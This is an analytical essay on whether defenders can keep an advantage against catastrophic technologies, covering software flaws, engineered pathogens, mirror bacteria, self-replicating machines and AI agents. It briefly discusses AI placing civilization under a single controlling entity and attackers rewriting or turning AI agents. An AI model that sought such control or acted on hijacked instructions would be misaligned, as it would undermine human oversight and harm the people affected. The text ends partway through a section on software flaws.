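The number of exploitable flaws can fall sharply while the chance of having at least one barely changes. When each side finds 993 of the 1,000 flaws, the number that are exploitable is 97 percent below its peak, yet the attacker almost certainly still has at least one. That drop greatly helps a company that suffers many small break-ins. But if one successful attack could devastate civilization, defenders would benefit little until they had found practically every flaw.

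Searching harder than the defender hardly helps an attacker when effort is high, but it helps a good deal when effort is low. When the defender's effort is 7, an attacker who searches three times as hard still expects to have only about 0.9 exploitable flaws, because there is almost nothing left to find. If the defender's effort stays at 0.69 while the attacker doubles its own, exploitable flaws rise from 250 to 375.

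Better tools for finding flaws have the same effect in the model as more spending on both sides, so automation could favor attackers for a while and defenders later. Measurements of what AI systems can do in cyberattacks give some evidence of how far this shift has progressed. Automated searches may also turn up the same flaws more often than human searches do, which would favor defenders because a flaw that both sides find is no use to the attacker.

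The calculation assumes a fixed number of flaws and instant repair. In practice, programmers keep writing new code, and a repair does not protect users until they install it. Suppose new code adds 100 flaws a month and repairs take half a month to reach users. Even if both sides discover every flaw immediately, about 50 will be open at any moment, and more searching will not reduce that number. To reduce it, defenders would have to write safer code or distribute repairs faster.

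New technologies can also alter an existing form of conflict or create a new one, which Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish from growth in investment. Cyberattacks did not exist before computers, and a defender that has fixed every flaw in its software is no safer from a weapon that does not depend on software. So even if growing investment eventually makes defenders safe from one kind of attack, that is little evidence that they will be safe from the next kind.

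### Attackers who do not want the prize

Contest models usually assume that the winner gets something worth having. In a common version, two sides compete for a prize worth V, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If both maximize their expected profit, each spends V/4. For a prize worth $100 million, each side spends $25 million. If fighting would destroy 80 percent of the prize, each would spend only $5 million. *The theory of contests*, a survey of such models, allows the size of the prize to depend on what the contenders do, which can account for this kind of destruction.

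*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage and worst when offense has a moderate one, because they must then pay for heavy armaments and still suffer large wars when deterrence fails. When offense has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and cheaper. That might be true of a war for territory, but in Bostrom's easy nukes scenario, each quick, cheap attack could destroy a city.

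Heavy destruction at least discourages attackers who hope to profit. In *The analytics of continuing conflict*, Hirshleifer (1988) assumes that people, groups and nations are rational and self-interested, and fight only as far as it seems profitable. Jervis's comparison of nuclear deterrence to a strong defense likewise depends on leaders not wanting their own countries destroyed. Neither retaliation nor the destruction of what they could seize would deter members of the apocalyptic residual, so defenders have to prevent their attacks or limit the damage.

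## Could a defensive advantage last through every future discovery?

To last, a decentralized order would have to keep its defensive advantage through one new kind of conflict after another. The argument that it must eventually fail has four premises:

1. Research can reach a technology that would let someone devastate civilization.
2. Someone reaches it while the order is still decentralized.
3. No adequate defense is ready in time.
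4. Someone uses it, on purpose or by accident.

One technology that satisfies all four is enough, however many others the defenders have mastered.

### Is there anything to find?

Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) uses the term "recipes for ruin" for simple, easily executed and nearly ungovernable recipes that could end humanity or at least do catastrophic damage. Nielsen contrasts a vulnerable world with a "friendly" one, in which civilization, even if it stays semi-anarchic, is extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable. Many positions lie between the two.

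Expert intuition is a poor guide to what future discoveries will make possible. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at Annapolis, was sure "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen has some sympathy for him, because without knowing nuclear physics, nobody would expect two inert lumps of metal to destroy a city when brought together quickly.

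The energy in a bomb is also cheap. Nielsen estimates that if someone could efficiently turn electricity into a nuclear explosion, each kiloton would cost about $50,000. An American B83 bomb costs even less, about $8,000 per kiloton. So an easier way to make the fissile material would remove much of what keeps nuclear weapons rare.

To show how a vulnerability could stay hidden, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains thinly coated in magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one and think their world is safe. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and use its oxygen. Once scientific progress led their chemists to understand this, anyone with a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the planet alight. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example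 doesn't depend on the details.

There are also reasons for hope. Nielsen used to think that whether recipes for ruin exist depended only on the laws of physics and the existing level of technology, but he now thinks that other facts about the world matter too. Whether a virus causes a pandemic depends on its hosts' immune systems, and fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and flame-resistant materials. A discovery that would ruin one civilization might therefore be harmless to another that made it later. Nielsen also expects that most possible technologies will never be found, because there are far too many ways to arrange matter for anyone to search them all.

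None of this gives a probability that a defensive advantage will last. An inventor could disprove the view that it will by finding a cheap way to destroy everything, but nobody can confirm that view by examining every possible technology. It seems quite possible that such a destructive technology exists, but less certain that anyone will discover it.

### Would the order still be decentralized?

If a singleton takes control before the dangerous discovery, civilization might survive, but the decentralized order would already be over. For a decentralized order to last forever, independent actors must be able to stop one another from using the technology without becoming a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense.

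A better reply is that one exception might not end the order, since independent states could survive a devastating attack. They would then have to regain their defensive advantage against that weapon before too many further attacks. The claim that one exception is enough is strictly true only if the weapon destroys nearly everyone at once or nobody ever learns to stop it.

### How long is the gap?

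The longer a defense takes to develop, the more likely an attack is to come first. Sotos's model assumes that E actors are able to attack and that each has a yearly chance P of doing so. If the defense takes T years, the chance of an attack before it is ready is 1 − (1 − P)^(ET). With 1,000 actors and a yearly chance of one in 100,000 for each, that is 1 percent over one year, about 10 percent over ten years and 63 percent over a century. If the defense never arrives and nothing else changes, the chance approaches 100 percent.

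Delaying a dangerous invention can shorten the gap between its arrival and that of a defense, if work on the defense continues. Bostrom notes that even a month's delay could matter if the risk in each month is significant. He is answering scientists who say that someone else would make the discovery anyway. He replies that if a scientist's work really made no difference to when a discovery came, the work would be a waste of time and money.

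Sotos gives several reasons to expect long gaps, though he admits his reasons are speculative. After inventing a defense, people must test it, manufacture it, perhaps in billions of doses, and distribute it before the attack takes hold. Some attacks may have no possible defense, for example if they exploit something that living things need to survive. Someone must also decide to activate the defense, so an attacker can target the people who decide. An alternative is to give everyone the means of protection and let them choose when to use it, but Sotos thinks this would require a government to trust its population more than any has so far.

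Defenders could defeat every attack and still remain exposed to the next one. Sotos supposes that living things have a million different weaknesses and that each takes a year to fix. If attackers are always ready to exploit another weakness once one is fixed, civilization is exposed for a million years, even though each fix takes only a year. This assumes that every weakness needs its own remedy. A defense that works without anyone identifying the weapon, as an air filter can, might protect against attacks on thousands of weaknesses at once.

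Secrecy may not delay dangerous discoveries for long. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a crude bomb was so simple for someone who already had plutonium that he did not want to describe it. According to Nielsen, another physicist read the interview and worked out a design.

The last premise is therefore the easiest to accept for a vulnerability that stays open. It is false only if the number of actors able to exploit the vulnerability, or their willingness to do so, falls to zero or keeps falling fast enough. Sotos does not know whether anything short of perfect surveillance could reduce P to zero.

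### Adding up the hazards

Together, these premises determine a hazard for each discovery, which is the probability that it leads to devastation if no earlier one has. Suppose one discovery in a hundred is dangerous enough to cause devastation, defenders are late for a fifth of those, and someone uses half of the ones that defenders are late for. The hazard is then 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1 percent.

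If the hazards are h₁, h₂ and so on, the chance of surviving N discoveries is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_N). If every hazard is 0.1 percent, this chance is 0.999^N, which is 37 percent after 1,000 discoveries and less than 1 percent after 5,000. Halving the hazard raises these figures to 61 percent and 8 percent, but it only doubles the number of discoveries that civilization can make before its chance of survival falls to any given level.

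The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the hazard per discovery and there is no standard way to count discoveries. Dividing every discovery into ten smaller steps would give ten times as many discoveries, each with about a tenth of the hazard, and the overall risk would be the same.

Defenders might of course improve. But a falling hazard isn't enough if it falls too slowly:

| Hazard of the nth discovery | Survival after 1,000 | After 5,000 | After 1 million | Forever |
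|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 37% | 0.7% | Almost 0 | 0 |
| 0.1/n | 47% | 40% | 24% | 0 |
| 0.1/n² | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Civilization has a nonzero chance of surviving forever only if the hazards have a finite sum and none of them is certain to be fatal. When hazards are small, the chance of surviving them all is roughly e^(−S), where S is their sum. The series 0.1 + 0.1/2 + 0.1/3 + … grows without limit, so the chance of survival falls toward zero, even though the thousandth discovery has a hazard of only one in 10,000. The series 0.1 + 0.1/4 + 0.1/9 + … never exceeds about 0.164, so civilization has a good chance of surviving forever.

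A defensive advantage can therefore last without perfect protection against every discovery, but the protection must keep improving, because any fixed hazard, however small, will eventually lead to disaster if discoveries never end. The difference between the two falling hazards is smaller for a civilization that makes a limited number of discoveries. With a hazard of 0.1/n, it would still have about a 9 percent chance of surviving ten billion discoveries.

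### When discoveries are connected

Many discoveries are linked, although we have treated them as independent so far. Bostrom pictures discoveries as balls drawn from an urn, some of them joined by elastic bands. If several dangerous technologies arrive together, defenders have to respond to all of them at once. Helpful discoveries can also be linked to dangerous ones. Better medicine, for instance, lowers the hazard of many later discoveries in biology, and this is one way the hazards might fall fast enough for a defensive advantage to last.

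Connections between discoveries also matter because the same unknown facts may govern all of them. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is friendly and no discovery has any hazard, and an even chance that each has a hazard of 0.2 percent. The average hazard is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of surviving 5,000 discoveries is about 50 percent, compared with 0.7 percent if every discovery had a hazard of 0.1 percent. Further discoveries would barely lower that chance, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the world is friendly.

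Sotos writes that survival would be shorter if P varied around its average. This is right if P differs from actor to actor, since one person who is certain to attack can end civilization at once, however peaceful everyone else is. But if all actors share the same unknown P, the uncertainty makes long survival more likely, as in the example of the friendly world.

### When nothing is left to discover

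A constant risk per discovery does not imply a constant risk per year. If only 500 important discoveries remain and each has a 0.1 percent chance of destroying civilization, civilization has a 61 percent chance of surviving them all, whether they take ten years or ten thousand. The yearly risk would be about 5 percent at fifty discoveries a year and 0.5 percent at five. Slower research would leave the total risk unchanged unless defenders used the extra time to prepare, as they probably would.

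At technological maturity, no new discoveries remain to create danger, but a permanent vulnerability would persist because someone could use the old weapon in any year. If that risk were only 0.01 percent a year, civilization would have an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years and almost no chance of lasting 100,000. Even with a finite stock of inventions, an order of independent actors could be safe forever only if it reached maturity without any permanent vulnerabilities or kept reducing the chance that anyone exploits those it has.

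Sotos modeled this kind of long-run risk to estimate L in the Drake equation, a formula for the number of civilizations in the galaxy that could communicate with others. L is the average time such a civilization lasts, and in his model it is always less than 1/(E × P) years. If E, the number of able actors, grows by 1 percent a year, a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190.

If the median civilization lasts about 700 years, only one in 10²⁴ would be left after 56,000 years. The visible universe has roughly 10²⁴ stars, so Sotos offers this as an explanation for why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations.

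That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that every civilization has the same constant E and P. If just one civilization in a billion found a lasting defense, a million billion out of 10²⁴ would survive. The sky may also be silent for other reasons, such as life being extremely rare. This silence is therefore poor evidence that technology destroys civilizations.

### Is the danger temporary?

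The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilizations enter a "time of perils" when they first acquire the power to destroy themselves. Some learn to set limits and survive, while others perish. If he was right, the hazard is high now but will soon be low.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect this. He writes about existential risk, which covers human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential, a higher threshold than devastation. For the sake of argument, he assumes a pessimistic 20 percent risk per century. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity could expect only about four more centuries.

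A time of perils can lead to a long future only if it is short and the risk afterward is very low. If the risk of extinction is 20 percent per century, humanity has a 64 percent chance of surviving two dangerous centuries, an 11 percent chance of surviving ten, and about one chance in 70,000 of surviving fifty. Thorstad uses such figures to argue about how much priority to give to reducing risk now. If the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1 percent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries of human life. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century, because something else would probably destroy humanity later.

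Sagan expected wisdom to catch up with power. Thorstad finds this too vague, and doubts that plausible gains in wisdom would be large enough to bring a lasting drop in risk. If countries learned to act for humanity as a whole, for example, a state with 5 percent of the world's people would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent a global disaster. That would help a great deal, but he thinks far more is needed.

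In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, producing consumer goods raises existential risk and producing safety lowers it. As people become richer, further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so it makes sense to move workers and research into safety. Risk may rise for a while, but under certain conditions it then falls exponentially toward zero, leaving a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

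A participant in the online discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suspected, but had not checked, that the result depends mainly on safety research reducing risk exponentially and quickly enough. The speed does matter. If the yearly risk starts at 1 percent and shrinks by a fiftieth each year, the yearly risks add up to 0.5 and civilization has about a 61 percent chance of lasting forever. If the risk shrinks by only a two-hundredth each year, the total is 2 and the chance is about 13 percent.

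Thorstad objects that the greatest risks come more from new technology, such as artificial intelligence and engineered pathogens, than from consumption. Safety often needs new technology too, which may bring its own risks. A machine that could push asteroids away from Earth could also push them toward it, and some of the people most worried about existential risk oppose developing one for this reason. He also points out that Aschenbrenner's result assumes society divides its resources in the best possible way. In practice, each country would prefer others to pay for everyone's safety. This last objection is especially serious for a decentralized order, where nobody can make all the actors contribute.

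Protecting people against one danger at a time may not be enough either. In *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), Matthew Rendall criticizes Thorstad's treatment of space settlement but agrees that removing particular risks would not solve the problem, since new ones seem to keep appearing.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that artificial intelligence puts civilization under a single entity that can manage the risks. That might end the dangerous period, but it would also end the decentralized order.

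His objections are good reasons not to assume that safety is coming, but they don't show that the danger will last. More powerful technology could favor defenders, and someone might yet supply the details he asks for. A permanent defensive advantage, however, would require even more than Sagan's hypothesis, because the risk would have to keep falling after the time of perils was over. Even if the risk held steady at 0.1 percent per century, which would be a remarkable achievement, humanity would have only about one chance in 22,000 of surviving a million years.

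### What does survival so far prove?

People have made a huge number of inventions without drawing a black ball, which Bostrom puts down to luck rather than careful policy. This record is evidence against a very high risk per discovery. If the risk were 10 percent, surviving even 100 discoveries would be extremely unlikely. But the record is consistent with a risk of 0.1 percent, at which a civilization would have a 37 percent chance of making 1,000 discoveries unharmed.

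The record for nuclear weapons is even shorter. If the chance of a devastating nuclear war had been 1 percent each year since 1945, the world would have had about a 44 percent chance of avoiding one so far. President Kennedy later estimated that the Cuban missile crisis alone had a chance of between one in three and one in two of leading to nuclear war.

A selection effect also limits what survivors can learn from their history about how likely they were to die, because only survivors are left to study it. If people on a thousand planets discovered a technology that usually kills everyone, and people on ten of those planets survived, the historians on all ten would find an unbroken record of survival, just as they would if the technology were harmless.

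This effect is much weaker for disasters that leave most people alive. If an invention had killed 15 percent of humanity, the other 85 percent would know about it. Since no such event has happened, we have evidence that inventions have not often been devastating, but this doesn't help us judge the risk of extinction.

Some people make a similar argument from nature. In Kurt Vonnegut's fiction, "ice-nine" is a form of ice that freezes any water it touches. They argue that if it were easy to make, it would have formed by chance at some point in billions of years, and we would not exist. Nielsen thinks this is reasonable up to a point, but water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that nature has tried only a tiny fraction of them. Someone who understood water well could go straight to the dangerous arrangements instead of searching at random.

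Future inventions may differ from most past ones because researchers now have far better tools for finding powerful effects than the people who invented plows and steam engines. Most past inventions could not have devastated civilization however badly anyone used them, so surviving them is little evidence that humanity would survive more powerful ones.

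## Could defenses stop engineered pathogens and self-replicating machines?

Unlike a bomb, a pathogen or self-copying machine can multiply into millions of copies after a single release. Whether defenders can stop it depends on how fast they respond relative to how fast it multiplies. The cost ratios that describe a fight between armies are little help in predicting the outcome.

### Growth before containment

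Suppose cases double every d days and defenders stop the spread T days after the first infection. By then, one case has become 2^(T/d) cases. If cases double every three days, a 60-day delay allows 20 doublings, or about a million cases, while a 30-day delay allows 10 doublings, or about a thousand cases.

| Delay before containment | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 6 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1,024 | 32 |
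| 60 days | 1 million | 1,024 |
| 90 days | 1.1 billion | 33,000 |
| 120 days | More than the world population | 1 million |

Only the ratio of response time (T) to doubling time (d) matters, so making a disease spread half as fast helps as much as responding twice as fast. But curing half of the patients on a single day sets the outbreak back by only one doubling.

The formula stops working when few people are left to infect. With a three-day doubling time, it reaches eight billion cases on about day 99, but by then many of the people each patient meets have already had the disease. Under the logistic curve, the simplest correction, about half the population has caught it by that day. Households and cities run out of people to infect long before the world does.

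Changes in behavior can slow the spread much earlier. If frightened people stayed at home from day 30 and the doubling time rose from three days to six, there would be about 33,000 cases on day 60 instead of a million. But people can't react to an infection that nobody has noticed, so the formula may hold quite well at the start.

An outbreak shrinks once each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, R. Defenders have to prevent more than two thirds of infections if R starts at 3, and more than nine tenths if it starts at 10.

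### Which biological defenses are fast enough?

Vaccines are usually too slow to stop the first wave. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators in Britain and the United States authorized the first vaccines that December, which was very fast for a vaccine. But if cases doubled every three days and nothing else slowed them, even a vaccine ready in 100 days would arrive after the disease had reached most of the world. Other defenses have to slow the spread while people develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

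Genetic sequencing can give those defenses an earlier start. Most tests detect one particular pathogen, but a laboratory can sequence all the genetic material in a wastewater sample and find something nobody was looking for. Suppose a program in a city of ten million people detects an outbreak at 10,000 cases. A program 100 times as sensitive would detect it at 100 cases, about 20 days earlier if cases double every three days. A few sampling sites can cover a whole city, so monitoring costs little per person, but the warning is useful only if people can act on it.

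People who already have respirators can put them on immediately, and respirators work even against pathogens that nobody has identified. If a respirator prevents 95 percent of infections, and people wear one in a share c of the encounters that would otherwise spread the disease, R falls to R × (1 − 0.95c). If R starts at 3, c has to exceed 70 percent to bring R below 1, which might be possible for a few weeks. If R starts at 10, c has to be almost 95 percent, which is probably not achievable because people eat, sleep and live with their families.

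If a reusable respirator costs $30, one for each of the world's eight billion people would cost $240 billion. An attacker might spend a tiny fraction of that, so attack would have an enormous advantage when measured by cost ratio. But a defensive advantage requires that the world can afford to protect itself, and it could, because $240 billion is well under 1 percent of a year's world output. The poorest people, however, could not buy their own respirators.

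Air filters and germicidal ultraviolet lamps require much less effort from people, because they work without anyone changing their behavior. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of airborne germs is inversely proportional to the rate at which ventilation, filters and lamps remove them. Raising that rate from the equivalent of two air changes an hour to ten therefore cuts the concentration by 80 percent. If infections also fell by 80 percent in half of the places where a disease spreads, an R of 3 would fall only to 1.8. If they fell that much in 90 percent of the places where it spreads, R would fall to 0.84 and the outbreak would shrink.

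Fitting most of the world's buildings with air-cleaning equipment would take years. The owners would have to pay before any outbreak, and much of the benefit would go to people who never enter their buildings. Clean air also does little against a disease that spreads through water, food or insects.

These defenses work best together. Two measures that each independently halve transmission would reduce an R of 3 to 0.75. So defenders have a realistic chance of containing a moderately contagious airborne disease if they prepare, though a much more contagious one could still spread out of control.

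### Does AI help beginners in the laboratory?

These defenses would have to work more often if more people could make a dangerous pathogen, and AI might increase that number by teaching beginners skills that used to take years to learn. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading AI models with the safety classifiers turned off. They worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

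The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of that group completed each of 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong answers in the task that depended most on precise details, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

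If AI increased the number of capable attackers by that factor of 1.4, the median survival time in Sotos's example would fall from 700 years to about 500. The comparison is loose, because a student who completes one laboratory task is very far from being able to end civilization.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have replaced them. It is good evidence that models with high scores on biology benchmarks gave beginners little practical help at the time, but weak evidence about what beginners could do with today's systems. It is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills the students lacked.

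### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be a synthetic organism made from the opposite forms. Nobody has built one yet, and Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned against doing so in *Confronting risks of mirror life*.

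The warning's 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and several scientists who had spent years working toward mirror life. In Think Global Health, two of the 38 write that someone could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years, and that the bacteria might resist many of the body's immune mechanisms. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many of the remaining steps prove hard. A 300-page technical report accompanied the warning. McCarty and Moorhouse summarize it in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, writing that mirror organisms could spread quickly across the world, fatally infect people and drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction.

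Such a bacterium would not fit the growth model. An ordinary epidemic slows down as people become immune, but mirror bacteria might provoke little immunity and could also multiply in other species. Respirators and air filters should still stop them, because a filter traps particles whatever form their molecules take. But nobody can filter the air of a forest or a wheat field, so the food supply might collapse even if people stayed healthy indoors.

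These are predictions about an organism that does not exist, and they could be wrong. Even so, the warning is an encouraging example of researchers recognizing a possible black ball from its predicted properties, at least a decade before anyone could create it. Katarzyna Adamala, who used to work toward mirror cells, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that she could list the remaining steps. They would take substantial money and effort, so few laboratories could attempt them, which makes restraint easier.

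The scientists also called for a wide public discussion. *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* mentions plans for follow-up meetings, including one in Britain and one in Singapore, to examine the findings and discuss prevention. An agreement among today's specialists might last for years, but it would become harder to keep as the tools improved, because a single laboratory that disagreed could build the organism.

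### Machines that copy themselves

Self-replicating machines are much more speculative than engineered pathogens. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything from common materials, including more assemblers. He warned that artificial "bacteria" of this kind might outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Researchers came to call this the gray goo problem. Drexler was mainly worried about a release on Earth, though some writers also imagine replicators that travel between the stars.

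Nobody has built an assembler, and some nanotechnology researchers, including the chemist Richard Smalley, have doubted that anyone could. Drexler later changed his emphasis. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), which he wrote with Chris Phoenix, argues that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. Phoenix and Drexler thought runaway replicators were physically possible, but that nobody could build them with the tools of the time and nobody was planning to.

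This makes an accidental release much less likely, because the factory cannot survive outside its box. It offers less protection against someone who wants to build a replicator that can.

### How fast could replicators consume the biosphere?

The biosphere contains about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how quickly replicators could convert it into copies of themselves. He thinks the smallest plausible replicator would have about 70 million atoms and need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. Starting from one such machine, about 110 doublings would use up all the carbon in living things, which would take roughly three hours if nothing got in the way. However, several things would:

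| Scenario | What slows the machines | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal growth everywhere at once | Only the copying time | About 3 hours |
| Spread from a single release | Wind speed | At least a month |
| Global warming kept to about 4°C | Waste heat | About 20 months |
| Airborne machines that block the sun | Sunlight and carbon dioxide | 2 days |
| Machines that grow on bare rock until they match the mass of all living things | Sunlight | About 2.6 years |

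Waste heat is the most important limit on machines that eat living things. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of replicators releases about 100 megajoules. Once the machines give off as much heat as a given temperature allows, they can't build copies any faster, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. At a global average of 27°C, this slow stage begins when the machines amount to only 0.001 percent of the mass of living things. It lasts about seven months, and the last doubling takes nearly four of them.

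Self-replicating machines that grew faster would be hotter and so easier for satellites to detect. Freitas concludes that defenders who kept watch would have plenty of warning.

Freitas's 20 months is the time needed to consume the entire biosphere, but civilization would collapse long before that. Once heat limits the machines' growth, they grow steadily rather than exponentially, so they would consume a tenth of all living matter in about two months. The heat limit also depends on how much heat the machines release. If they released only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the planet's water. In 2000, Freitas knew of no design that came close to this efficiency, but later designs might.

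Airborne replicators would leave far less time. In this scenario, machines smaller than a thousandth of a millimeter run on sunlight and build copies of themselves out of air. They would block 1 percent of sunlight after about 1.85 days and nearly all of it after two days, leaving 3.5 hours in between to respond.

The machines double about every 32 minutes, so a detector a million times as sensitive would find them only 20 doublings, or about ten and a half hours, earlier. But once the machines had darkened the sky, they would have too little light to keep growing exponentially, which is why Freitas thinks defenders could still catch up.

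### Could active shields work?

Drexler proposed building active shields, machines that would hunt replicators as white blood cells hunt germs. Animals have held off bacteria and viruses for a very long time, so he sees no reason to expect assemblers to favor attack permanently. Defenders also fight on their own territory, with supplies and positions prepared in advance.

Freitas argues that if a defending machine needs ten seconds to find and disable a replicator, and a replicator needs 100 seconds to copy itself, then each defender can hold ten replicators in check without copying itself. Wrecking a complicated machine is also usually easier than building one. Against the airborne replicators, he proposes launching 88 kilograms of defensive machines from each of a million sites, roughly one per town. They would spread a fine net over the whole planet and sweep the atmosphere in about 24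 hours. Since the sky would go dark within 3.5 hours of the first alarm, the defensive machines would have to be built and distributed before any attack.

The defenders' advantages shrink if the replicators multiply quietly and then switch from copying themselves to doing as much damage as possible. At that point, according to Freitas, preparation is the only advantage defenders fully keep. He therefore wants constant surveillance. Inspecting every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year would take some 10²¹ tiny machines and ten gigawatts, the output of about ten large power stations.

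A shield on that scale would itself be dangerous, because it would have to tell replicators from pollen, spores and harmless machines, and a mistake could make it attack what it was supposed to protect, as immune systems sometimes do. Redundancy can make hardware extremely reliable. In one of Drexler's examples, a bridge that needs five cables lasts about ten years if it has six, and more than ten million years if it has ten. But this works only if the cables break independently, and an attacker who found a flaw shared by every machine in a shield could disable them all.

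Timing may be the hardest problem. Drexler expects dangerous replicators to be far simpler to design than the systems that stop them, "just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system". So there would be a dangerous period when replicators were possible but shields were not. To get through it, he relies on a "leading force", probably controlled by one government or a group of them, to develop assemblers first. It would keep them in sealed laboratories and give the public limited versions that make only approved products. These measures would delay the danger, but he thinks only universal policing on a totalitarian scale could stop others indefinitely, and he considers that about as dangerous as the replicators.

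The leading force could use automated engineering to design shields. If its systems worked a million times faster than people, it could do a million years of ordinary research in one year. It would also have an overwhelming military advantage for a while, and Drexler expects it to stop rivals from catching up if the outcome of an arms race were in doubt. The shields would then face only attackers who gathered their resources in secret.

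That amounts to a singleton, or something very close to one. Without it, shields might have to withstand states with their own assemblers, and Drexler admits that the outcome of such an arms race would be hard to predict. His argument therefore gives much more reason to think that one dominant power could defend the world against replicators than that many independent powers could.

One alternative is never to build replicators, as scientists have recommended for mirror bacteria. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues that attempts to block research on molecular nanotechnology would fail, and would mostly slow down the responsible people who might develop defenses. Freitas avoids part of this problem by recommending an immediate international moratorium on machines that can forage and copy themselves, while simulations and research on defenses continue. This seems the better policy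 as long as defenders can learn what they need without building such machines.

### What would a society of AI agents lose?

AI agents cannot catch a disease, so an engineered pathogen would harm them only through its effects on people. People now run the power stations, repair the data centers and operate the chip factories, so a pandemic that killed or frightened away enough of these workers could shut down AI agents within weeks or months. If robots took over this work, agents could survive a disease that devastated humanity, and they would have less reason of their own to pay for air filters and vaccines. Mirror bacteria would pose a similar threat, but they could also destroy crops and starve the workers even if none of them became infected.

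Airborne replicators that blocked sunlight would threaten the power supply. A society that ran mostly on solar panels could lose nearly all of its electricity in an afternoon. Nuclear reactors could keep machines running even as crops failed.

Other replicators could attack the hardware. Freitas thinks the greatest near-term danger might come from simple machines that eat a single uniform material, such as tire rubber, asphalt or the insulation on electrical wiring. A replicator that ate insulation would do people little immediate harm, but it could destroy data centers and power lines at the same time. Keeping copies of an agent in many cities would not protect it if all their computers used wiring with the same insulation. Self-spreading software could still reach those copies much faster than any machine. Using several insulating materials would help. So would regular inspection and decontamination,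 which Freitas thinks may be enough to stop replicators of this kind.

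## Who gains as AI agents attack and defend software?

AI agents are software, and they run on computers that depend on other software. A flaw in a widely used program could therefore disable many agents at once, especially if they are identical copies. An attacker who took over their computers could also copy the agents, rewrite their instructions or turn them against other agents.

AI systems can practice on software easily, because a break-in on a test network gives a clear result and harms nobody. Partly for this reason, the security researcher Andrew Lohn thinks AI may have some of its largest and earliest effects on cyber conflict (*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, 2025). He adds that cyberattacks can in principle lead to disasters in almost every other field.

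### The life of a software flaw

A security flaw usually starts as an ordinary mistake. Suppose a programmer reserves space for a 100-character name and forgets to check the length of what visitors type. A longer entry overwrites neighboring memory, and a carefully written one may make the program run the visitor's commands.

If attackers notice the mistake first, they have a "zero-day", a flaw that defenders have had no time to repair. They turn it into an exploit, a working method of breaking in. If a defender reports the flaw, the developer writes and publishes a repair, called a patch. Publishing the patch creates a new danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch.

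| Step | How AI helps attackers | How AI helps defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Searches many programs, including neglected ones | Searches a company's own code before release |
| Exploit | Turns a flaw into a working attack | Reveals which flaws are most urgent |
| Patch | Compares versions to find what changed | Drafts and tests the repair |
| Installation | Finds machines without the patch | Tests the patch on local systems, though owners may still have to approve it |

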